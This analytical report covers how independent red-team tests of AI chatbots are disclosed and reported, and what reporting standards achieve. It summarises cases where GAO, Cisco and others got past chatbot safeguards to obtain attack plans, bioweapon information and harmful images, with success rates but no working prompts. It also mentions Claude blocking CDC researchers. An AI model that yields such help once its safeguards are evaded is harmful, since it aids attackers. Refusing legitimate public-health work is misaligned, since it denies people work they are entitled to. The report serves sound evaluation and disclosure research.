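Two other databases are more open. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and people check each one. It held 1,130 incidents in December 2024, according to Piao and colleagues. It records failures and the harms they caused, so a test in which nobody was hurt doesn't fit it well. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, so it suits test results better. An entry in either database can help other researchers find the problem, but it can't make a developer respond.

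Third parties also buy flaw reports that the developers won't. 0DIN offers $500 to $1,000 for a way around a model's safeguards, according to its *Program Scope*.

### Laws and codes

The strongest protection for testers is in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing. The ban on technical retaliation should stop developers from closing an evaluator's account. Evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

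This promise is close to what researchers asked for in 2024, but it covers few people. It applies to evaluators who have access under the code and study systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A charity that tests a model with a free account and 100 fraud prompts is probably not covered. The code mentions reporting channels and bug bounties only as examples of how a developer might monitor a model after launch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter that year, and Meta refused to sign.

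California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer" when they launch a new frontier model. An email address would seem to satisfy this, and the law doesn't require anyone to answer. It also requires a state office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but that category is far too narrow to cover the charity's findings. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but not outside testers.

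In the United States, outside testers' protection from federal charges depends on prosecutors' policy. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the main computer crime law over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. It's doubtful that testing whether a chatbot will help with fraud counts as security research. HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy to AI research, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Even an extended policy wouldn't stop a developer from suing testers or closing their accounts.

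### Which proposals developers have adopted

Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The policies in the table have improved on that in places, but none contains everything in the 2024 and 2025 proposals.

Developers have adopted reporting channels most widely, though in a basic form. Longpre and Appel wanted an interface that let people report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduced and fixed them. They criticised companies that offered only an email address. Anthropic and xAI still offer only that for reporting harmful answers. Microsoft's portal is closer to the proposal.

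Companies have only partly adopted the legal safe harbour. Anthropic and Microsoft promise not to sue, but their terms are written for security research, and each company decides for itself whether a tester acted in good faith. Companies have made less progress on the technical safe harbour. Microsoft waives some site rules for research within its bounty programme, and companies that adopt HackerOne's text make a similar waiver. None of the terms from Microsoft, HackerOne or Anthropic include a promise to restore an account suspended by mistake, which is the protection a tester sending 100 fraud prompts is most likely to need.

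Bounties now cover a few flaws outside security, mainly at OpenAI. A working form exists for the standard flaw report, but few organisations had agreed to receive these reports when FLARE-AI launched. No developer in the table has accepted the independent appeals panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed. Microsoft allows one request for reconsideration within 30 days, but its own staff make the final decision.

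## What published outside tests report

Outside testers can document their own work without anyone's permission, so their reports show what they think readers should know. Six tests that made the news between October 2025 and November 2026 came from a government auditor, a technology company, a security start-up, a campaign group, a scientist and a newspaper. Six cases drawn from the news can show how some testers report, but not how common each practice is. Academic tests such as *CAREBench*, which published human checks of its graders, are often better documented than these.

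### GAO's covert tests

In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office tested whether someone with bad intentions could use commercial chatbots to plan an attack. Its staff consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. They identified the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D.

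All four platforms produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but GAO's testers got past them. The testers worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could safely check, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO consulted the commander of a fire department's bomb squad and ran the experiment once on each platform.

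One run per platform is enough to support GAO's main claim, that these products gave this help, but it is weak evidence of how often any one of them would. A platform that produced a plan in only 5% of runs could have done so in GAO's single run by luck. The four results together are stronger evidence and probably weren't just luck. If the average success rate across the four platforms had been below about 47%, the chance of four successes in four independent runs would have been under 5%.

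A run in this test was a long session, though, and could have included many prompts. The number of prompts and accounts used to get each plan would show how much persistence it took. GAO's summary gives only the time, which GAO says could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The expert review is the strongest part of the test, because few readers could tell a workable plan from one that only sounds workable. GAO also says that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim has less support, because it compares the platforms with people who plan without AI, and GAO's summary describes no test of such people.

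The missing model versions limit the headline more than any other omission. ABC News reports that GAO redacted model information and specific results to prevent misuse. About seven months passed between the tests and the public release on 18 November, and the companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards in that time. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons, due to begin rolling out within weeks of 30 October. Someone who read the news in November was probably using a different system from the one GAO tested, and couldn't tell how different it was. The missing failure rate doesn't matter because GAO never claimed one.

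### What hiding the platforms' names protects

GAO names the four products but doesn't reveal which letter stands for which product, so a would-be attacker can't learn which one gave the most useful plan. The protection is modest, because the attacker still learns that all four gave a plan.

Using letters instead of names also protects the companies from a ranking that the test can't support. In GAO's results table, both bomb plans came with an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season and the other gave no timing. If the table had named the companies, newspapers could easily have ranked them on these results. But each platform had only one run, and one pair worked on the bomb scenario while the other worked on the grid scenario, so the differences could be due to chance or to the task.

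As a result, nobody outside GAO and the companies can match a failure to a fix. The company whose chatbot supplied the most dangerous plan faces no more public pressure than the other three. Customers can't consider the test results when choosing a product, and other researchers can't check whether a particular weakness has been fixed.

The companies can find out more, because GAO shared its findings with them on request, ABC News reports. The full report prints comments from all four companies, including about six pages from Anthropic and one from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, along with GAO's evaluation of them. Other testers could do the same, so that readers can see a developer's whole reply and don't have to depend on the tester's choice of quotations.

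GAO named the four products, so it could also have listed the model version, subscription tier and test dates for each one, while still using letters to hide which product produced which plan. A criminal might learn from the list that a certain version was vulnerable, but this would matter little once the developer had withdrawn that version. GAO could also tell a trusted body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which letter stands for which product, so that the body could check the fixes.

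### Cisco's tests in May and July

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI resist malicious requests. The study came from Cisco, which sells AI security products. It compared attacks made in a single message with attacks made over a conversation of several turns. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 2% to 65% of single-message trials and 8% to 88% of conversations, according to Geller in *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim*.

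Conversations give the attacker more chances, so success rates would be higher even if models were no weaker in conversations. Over five independent turns, a 2% single-message rate would become about 10%, and a 65% rate would become more than 99%. The rise in Cisco's figures therefore doesn't by itself show that long conversations weaken safeguards. To show that, a tester would need to compare each conversation with as many separate single messages as it has turns.

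Conley and Chang make a better argument when they report that the two methods rank the models differently. Extra chances alone would raise every model's rate but leave the ranking unchanged, except for random swaps between models with similar scores. If the reordering is larger than chance would produce, a buyer who relied on single-message scores could pick the wrong model.

In July, news outlets covered a Cisco test of AI models' safeguards against queries about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about such weapons. The headline continues, "Attack success rates hit 88%."

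The headline's 88% figure matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report, which was for the worst of 15 models. If the figure came from that report, the headline presented a rate for malicious requests in general as a rate for biological weapons. It also omitted the lowest rate, from a model that complied in 8% of conversations. A reader would reasonably conclude that chatbots help with biological weapons 88% of the time, which neither set of results shows.

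*Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026) has a headline about "bioweapon recipes", but the summary below it mentions only getting past biological safety barriers. Getting past a barrier doesn't guarantee a usable recipe, and only a qualified biologist could confirm that an answer is one. Constantin's subheading mentions biology experts who called some answers "dangerously accurate", but it seems to refer to answers that ChatGPT gave to ordinary users. A hurried reader could easily take it as a verdict on Cisco's test.

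The most damaging omission from the July headlines is therefore how the answers were judged. The lack of a rate for biological weapons wouldn't have mattered if the headline had claimed only that the researchers got past three chatbots' safeguards. Model versions are a problem in the May coverage too. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* refers to products such as ChatGPT and Claude, but there were 15 models from five companies, so one product name could cover several models with very different results.

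Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A test that counts only harmful answers can't detect this kind of mistake, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

### A start-up's image tests

In June 2026 the BBC reported that a British AI security start-up had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images. The researchers warned that people could use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) summarised the BBC's story and quoted OpenAI, which said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt.

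The claim is that the failure happened, so it doesn't need a rate or a margin of error. OpenAI's reply also makes the claim hard to doubt, because the company added safeguards after the investigation. The warning about deepfakes is weaker because The News International doesn't make clear whether the researchers produced any such images or only thought that someone could.

OpenAI's statement, as quoted, gives no date for the new safeguards. Anyone who tries similar prompts now and gets refusals can't tell whether the fix worked or the failure was always rare. The start-up could address this by publishing the dates of its tests and of any later checks.

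The name of the model is also doubtful. The News International calls GPT-5.4 the latest version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI had released an update to GPT-5.5 Instant three weeks earlier. The researchers may have run the test some time before the story appeared, or someone may have got the name wrong. A chatbot may also pass picture requests to a separate image model, so the language model's name might not fully identify the system that failed.

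The News International doesn't name the start-up either, although it quotes Jim Nightingale, one of the start-up's researchers. Readers have to search for his name to find the company and its original report. Without the company's name, they also can't check what it sells, which is relevant when a security firm reports a security problem.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than the older GPT-4o. The group tested both models with the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. It counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 (53%) and 52 from GPT-4o (43%).

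If the two models had answered separate sets of 120 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would run from GPT-5 being about 3 percentage points better to 21 points worse. That would be too weak for a headline saying that the new model is more harmful. But both models answered the same prompts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how far their failures overlap:

- If GPT-5 failed on all 52 prompts that GPT-4o failed on, plus 11 others, equally safe models would produce so one-sided a result only about once in 1,000 tests.
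- If the failures overlapped only as much as chance would predict, equally safe models would differ by this much in about one test in five.

The two totals fit either case. A news story that gives only the totals leaves out the number of prompts on which just one of the models failed, which is what the reader most needs.

OpenAI objected that the testers used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. This weakens claims about ChatGPT more than it weakens the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, because the app's safeguards could reverse the result only if they helped GPT-5 more than GPT-4o. In the study of delusional conversations by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o did much better in the app than through the API, and GPT-5 did somewhat worse. If the same were true of the Center's prompts, testing in the app would have widened the gap.

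Kirgis and colleagues also found GPT-4o to be the worse model overall, the opposite of the Center's ranking. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different prompts, model versions and definitions of harm. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust any headline that calls one model safer than another without saying what the test covered.

The Center's campaigning is a smaller problem, because the Center is open about its cause and readers who have the prompts, answers and grading rule can judge the result for themselves.

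### Chats supplied by a scientist

Some news stories rely on transcripts experts have collected. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared with the New York Times. In them, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave information relevant to biological attacks. Esvelt considered some other chats too dangerous to share. Dance also tells readers that Esvelt is known in the field as something of a Cassandra, which briefly and usefully discloses the tester's point of view.

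An expert who selects the most alarming chats can show that a failure happened without reporting how many chats were unremarkable. The more serious limit is that a genetic engineer knows which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so the chats don't show what a novice would get. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that experts told the Times a biological attack would still take considerable expertise.

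Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and didn't enable real-world harm, SFist reports. Esvelt's transcripts can't settle this, because they don't show what a chatbot adds to what someone could find in a library or with a search engine. The companies would also need evidence for their claim, such as sources that give the same information in an equally usable form.

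According to the extremism research network GNET, developers also responded to press reports of this kind by pointing out that many of the tests used earlier versions, and that newer models would refuse some of the most serious prompts. This doesn't excuse the earlier versions, which were on the market when people tested them. But the danger may have changed with newer versions, so a report should give the version and date of every chat. The word "some" also implies that the newer models would still answer other prompts, so it's worth asking developers which ones.

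RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a research report on the same subject, shows that naming the models takes little space. It reports dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Llama is an open-weight model, so other researchers can still run it. The "(new)" matters because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. "ChatGPT-4o" is less clear, since it could mean either the model in the app or a similarly named one in the API.

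The title of RAND's paper claims more than its dialogues alone can support. Showing that models increase the risk requires comparing people who have them with people who don't. In place of this comparison, RAND relies partly on past cases in which people carried out complex technical work, an argument that may be persuasive but doesn't measure the models' effect.

### A newspaper's own test

The Guardian published its own test on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the newspaper asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, Gemini did so after a differently worded request, and Claude said it would not make such an edit.

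A small newsroom could repeat this test in an afternoon. The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the edit exposed no real person, but a photograph of a real woman might have triggered other protections. Readers can see for themselves whether the hijab is gone, though they may disagree about whether the edit is harmful.

The three successful edits need little documentation beyond the dated conversations and pictures. Claude's refusal is harder to interpret. If the Guardian asked only once, a chatbot that makes the edit half the time would have had an even chance of appearing safe. Readers would also want to know whether Claude could edit pictures in that app, because a refusal from a chatbot without an image editor shows nothing about its safeguards. Gemini was also given different wording, so a ranking would be fair only if the Guardian had put both wordings to all four chatbots.

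### How much of the method reaches the public

The table shows what five short public accounts of these tests include. An item missing from the table may still appear in the tester's full report.

| Account | Version and date | Access surface | Attempts | How testers judged the answers | Developer's side | Tester's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's summary of its own test | Partly: season only | Missing | Partly: time taken | Partly: expert interviews and other checks | Partly: replies in one sentence | Stated: auditor working for Congress |
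| ABC News on GAO | Partly: month, and that GAO withheld model details | Missing | Partly: one run each | Partly: one expert's job | Stated: findings shared on request, with replies | Stated: nonpartisan watchdog, and who requested the work |
| Constantin on Cisco, headline and summary | Missing | Missing | Partly: within five turns | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| The News International on the image tests | Partly: doubtful model name, no test date | Partly: "public version" of ChatGPT | Missing | Missing | Partly: reply only | Partly: unnamed security start-up |
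| Bot Mutiny's short summary of the Guardian's test | Partly: publication date | Missing | Partly: says that Gemini got a second wording | Partly: describes the edit | Missing | Partly: names the newspaper |

None of the five reports gives a reliable model version or says whether the testers used free or paid accounts. All five name the products, and most put the most alarming result first. Some details were already missing from what the tester released. ABC News, for example, couldn't print the model versions because GAO had redacted them. Other details were lost when one outlet summarised another, as when The News International summarised a BBC report on the start-up's work.

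ABC News reported that each platform had a single run, an important fact that GAO's own summary leaves out. But its article opens by saying that the leading platforms made plans for homemade bombs and mass-casualty attacks, when only two of the four did. The correct division appears further down, so anyone who stopped after the first paragraph would have a wrong idea of the result.

Bot Mutiny, a much smaller outlet, told readers it had read GAO's summary page but not the 61-page report. It also pointed out that the summary doesn't show how often ordinary users could get the same results. Both statements fit in a few lines, and similar ones would improve most news stories about AI tests.

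### Whether testers use the checklists

None of the five accounts in the table mentions a published reporting checklist or a flaw report form. The opening pages of GAO's report cite two NIST documents, but only as sources on the risks of generative AI.

Timing explains part of this. OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, after GAO had run its tests. The International Network finished its guide and the FLARE-AI tool launched in July, a month after the BBC's story about the image tests. STREAM and audit cards date from 2025 and were available to all the testers except perhaps the scientist and the RAND researchers, but a campaign group could easily have thought neither was meant for it.

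Some evaluators use the new standards. METR and SecureBio, for example, have used AEF-1, but both work with developers by agreement. The evaluators who helped write the standards seem to have been the first to use them.

The outside testers appear to have followed the customs of their own professions instead. Auditors normally let the organisations concerned comment, and GAO printed their letters in full. Security researchers are used to measuring how often an attack works, and Cisco reported attack success rates for 15 models. Reporters quote the company's response. A checklist for outside tests might therefore spread faster through auditors' manuals and newsroom guidelines than as another document from AI specialists.

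### The Evaluation Cards audit

Campaigners and journalists aren't the only ones who document tests poorly. In the Evaluation Cards project, Ghosh and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring method. Of the 50,461 resulting combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

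An entry for an ordinary benchmark needed only the temperature and the maximum answer length. Yet 93.9% of entries lacked the temperature and 95.6% lacked the length limit. Entries for tests of AI agents also needed details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work, and none included either.

Ghosh and colleagues also examined 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had published results. On average, the outside parties filled in only 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers filled in none. The difference may be due more to software than to diligence, because many independent evaluators run standard test programs that record settings automatically, whereas developers often announce scores in a blog post.

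Testers probably disclose more than the 96.5% figure suggests. The project collects results from test software, public leaderboards and volunteers, so its database may lack a temperature that a paper reports in its appendix. A blank can also be correct if the developer has fixed the temperature. But even if these reasons explained half of the incomplete entries, nearly half of all the results would still be hard to repeat.

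The audit's minimum also omits the date, the access surface and the type of account, which an outside test of an app needs to report. An entry could pass by giving a temperature and a length limit without making clear which product the tester used. If GAO's testers used ordinary consumer apps, they couldn't have supplied either setting and would have failed.

Missing settings matter most when two results disagree. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model in the same way, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for the number of questions. Others may come from different settings, but nobody can tell which gaps those are without a record of the settings.

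## Whether reporting standards improve reports, and what they cost

No study seems to have measured whether a checklist changes what outside testers report about AI models. Medicine has used such checklists the longest, and medical researchers have run experiments on them.

### CONSORT in medical journals

CONSORT is a list of items that reports of randomised clinical trials should include. Medical researchers and editors created it in 1996, and more than 600 journals had endorsed it by 2012. For example, a report should explain how the trial's staff hid the next patient's treatment from the people enrolling patients (allocation concealment).

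In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarised a systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In its main comparison, journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but only five of the differences were significant at the review's strict 1% level. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 20% of trials in other journals did so, about 36% of trials in endorsing journals would.

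None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so careful journals may have been more likely to endorse it. Three of the five people who wrote the summary also lead the CONSORT group, though they disclose this and conclude only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting. A wider review of nine guidelines, cited in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, found the evidence on endorsement inconclusive.

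Endorsing a reporting standard often requires little of journals or authors. A journal counted as an endorser if it had published an editorial in favour of CONSORT or recommended it in its instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how many journals checked whether authors had followed it.

Even a compulsory checklist may not improve reports much. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues examined 12 trials from three journals that require authors to submit a CONSORT checklist (*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, 2018). Six used the wrong version. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched the published paper. Twelve papers are too few to estimate the error rate reliably, but all 12 had passed through editors and peer reviewers, and the completed checklists may have falsely reassured them.

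### Asking and checking

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether reports improve when a journal asks for a checklist that nobody reads. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete ARRIVE, a checklist for animal studies, and to give the page where each item appeared. No paper in either group met every item. The request improved only one of the 38 sub-items, the description of how the animals were kept, which 74% of papers in that group met compared with 52% in the other.

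Reminding peer reviewers of reporting standards didn't clearly improve reports. In a trial at seven journals, Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed reviewers a list of ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly (*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, 2023). The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of those items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second trial, on papers describing planned studies, the figures were 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without.

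Two stricter approaches worked better. In May 2013 the Nature journals began to require life-science authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) looked at four basic items in papers on animal experiments, such as whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random. The number of papers reporting all the relevant items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181, which means about five in six still left something out. In similar papers from other journals, the number went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation for the rise. The timing may have mattered, because authors revising a paper for a Nature journal have a strong reason to do what the editors ask.

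The other approach was to have an expert do the checking. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, ran a randomised trial with 24 manuscripts at the journal BMJ Open. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items and sent the authors specific requests. Those manuscripts adequately reported about 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the rest. After adjusting for initial completeness, the gain was 1.4 items, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.6. Each check took 87 minutes on average, or about an hour for every extra item reported. The trial was small and had one checker, and the team estimated scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected before revision.

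The medical evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that publishing a voluntary checklist for AI tests would improve reports much. Improvement seems more likely if someone with power over publication asks for the missing facts.

### Checklists at AI conferences

AI researchers have had their own compulsory checklists since 2019, when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required one. That year 34% of those asked said the answers were useful for evaluating the submission, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

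Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences on language technology in 2020 and 2021. Reporting was higher on eight of ten items than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand, but it barely changed from one conference to the next. Some of the rise may not be real, because the later figures are authors' own claims. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it.

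Papers with more yes answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with a yes for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of these papers' authors had ticked every box without thinking. They recommended publishing the completed forms to make authors accountable for their answers.

EMNLP, one of the four conferences, did this in 2025, and the forms were still often filled in carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 answers. Authors who answer no to an item are supposed to explain why, but in the main part of the conference 44.9% of the explanations were blank or at most ten words long. About 6% of the checklists contradicted themselves. Word count is a crude test, since ten words can be enough to explain why an item doesn't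 apply. No earlier set of private forms exists for comparison, so publication may have helped somewhat.

NeurIPS now enforces its checklist more strictly. The organisers reject any paper submitted without one before it reaches reviewers, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). This ensures that researchers fill in the checklist, but not that they do so truthfully. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist verifies what researchers intended to do rather than what they did, and that someone who had made up their results could fill it in as easily as anyone else.

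### Developers' reports scored against STREAM

The closest thing to a score for AI safety reports comes from STREAM, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time.

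Two analysts separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three analysts then reviewed the marks together, settled disagreements by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

The o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in the Claude report was 11 of 23, and in the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report met seven of the criteria at all. The missing items included:

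- an example of a test question
- full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion

The three reports left out different things. A report combining the best practice from each would have at least partially met 16 of 23 criteria, so developers could make much of the improvement just by copying their competitors.

One case shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virus laboratories, so a reader would have seen no progress between the two models. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, but not how the choice might affect the result. The makers published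 their recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

All three analysts also helped write STREAM, so they were judging reports by their own idea of what matters. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores can't show whether it improves reports. They are a useful baseline for scoring the same companies' 2026 reports, but no later scoring against STREAM appears to be public.

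The nearest substitute, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), uses a different list. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang built an automated system that scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The newer score covers documentation in general and STREAM covers one kind of test in detail, so Anthropic's 80% is compatible with the Claude report's 11 of 23, and a developer could quote whichever score looked better.

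### Objections to a minimum standard

**Reporting would burden small testers most.** A charity with two staff would face the same list as a developer with a safety department. But most of the items, such as the date, the account and the number of trials, take minutes if the tester notes them during the test. Having a person check an AI grader takes much more work, but a tester with only 100 answers can avoid this by grading them by hand. Little data exists on how much work reporting takes. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for reporting AI tests, calls for studies that measure both the effort of reporting and how well readers understand the result.

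Developers could use an empty field to dismiss a true finding, but they can already do that by saying they "could not reproduce" it, and with a list they at least have to name what is missing. The standard should say that a missing fact limits only the claims that depend on it. For example, GAO's omission of the model versions makes it hard to say who is still at risk, but it doesn't cast doubt on the attack plans. If only the developer knows the missing fact, such as the temperature in its app, the developer should supply it or drop the objection.

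**A completed form can make a poor test look good.** This is the most serious objection, and the mismatched CONSORT forms support it. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. An honest form still helps, because it lets readers see the test's weaknesses. For example, the study of the Nature journals gave credit to papers that disclosed that the people assessing the results knew which animals had been treated. But a form can't expose a dishonest tester, which requires someone else to read the full conversations.

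**A few details in a report can help people misuse a model**, mainly the prompts, the answers and any method of getting round safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out, giving them to an independent body and printing a statement from that body in the report. When Reed and colleagues scored the three reports, they were prepared to count such a statement as meeting the criterion. A charity without contacts at a government institute could ask a university scientist to do this instead, though readers would have to decide how far to trust the scientist.

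**A launch is news for only a few days.** McCaslin and colleagues say developers also write their reports under intense time pressure, and argue that a common list saves time because nobody has to work out what to include. That seems right for the plain facts, but a list doesn't shorten the time needed to check a grader or the week a developer gets to respond. A newsroom in a hurry can report on the first day that the failure happened and publish the rate once it has been checked. The second story will probably get less attention, which is a real loss for the newsroom, but the alternative is to publish a percentage that nobody has checked.

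### Which remedies would work

The first remedy is to require less information for smaller claims. To show that a failure occurred, a tester could report five things: the product and model as displayed, the date and time, the type of account and access, the complete conversation, and who confirmed that the answer was harmful. Hair and colleagues suggest concentrating on key items, and the successful check at BMJ Open covered only eight. A short list isn't enough by itself, since the emails to peer reviewers had only ten items and made no clear difference. A headline writer may also turn one failure, reported using the short list, into a general claim. An editor could prevent this by asking for the full list whenever the headline contains a percentage or a ranking.

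A method note beside the article would cost almost nothing to print. Most readers will skip it, and the EMNLP forms show that people can fill in a document carelessly even when it is public. The note would mainly help other reporters, who often have only the first outlet's story to work from, and researchers who want to repeat the test.

Testing software can automatically record the time, the model name, the settings and the number of trials. This should work well for tests through an API, but software can't record why a tester chose the prompts or who paid for the work, and it doesn't help a volunteer who pastes prompts into a phone. Its records also don't always reach the public. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the website of the project that audited published results, shows that 78% of results lack at least one detail of the set-up. The figure was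 96.5% in the project's June audit, but the collection has grown since then, so reporting habits may not have changed.

AI models could do part of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an assistant for authors that NeurIPS tried in 2024. Such a tool can detect that a draft gives a percentage without the number of trials, but it can't check whether the number is true. It would cost very little compared with 87 minutes of an expert's time.

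The evidence is strongest for reporting standards that an editor or funder requires, provided that someone reads the answers and sends incomplete reports back.

### Who could enforce a standard

Only a journalist's own editors can hold a story until the facts are complete. Editors want to avoid corrections, and a documented test is easier to defend when a developer complains. But they also want to publish before their competitors, and the accurate headline is often the duller one. Under that pressure, a five-item check that takes a few minutes has a fair chance of being used, but a 30-item form doesn't.

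Editors also have some power over security firms and campaign groups, which want press coverage. A newspaper could refuse to print a failure rate unless the tester states how many trials it ran and how it judged the answers. The rule would work best if several large outlets adopted it, because otherwise the tester would take the story elsewhere.

Security firms have weak reasons to adopt a standard, since an alarming figure helps sell their products. Their customers have better reasons, because a company choosing between models or filters needs comparable figures. A large buyer could ask for the full list before signing a contract. Security conferences could also require a completed list from speakers, as NeurIPS does for papers, although organisers who want a full programme may not enforce this strictly.

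Funders could make the last payment of a grant depend on a complete report. This would reach many academics and campaign groups. But a foundation that shares a group's cause may be happy with a dramatic number, so it should have someone outside the campaign check the report.

Professional evaluators such as SecureBio have started to regulate themselves through AEF-1. They have good reason to, because they depend on invitations from developers and the trust of governments. Newspapers and firms with a product to sell don't depend on either, so they lack this reason to regulate themselves.

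Developers shouldn't enforce a standard, because they benefit when a critical report fails it. They could encourage its use by promising to rerun any test whose report is complete and to publish their own figures in the same format. Testers would then have a reason to write complete reports, and a developer that broke the promise would find it harder to dismiss the result.
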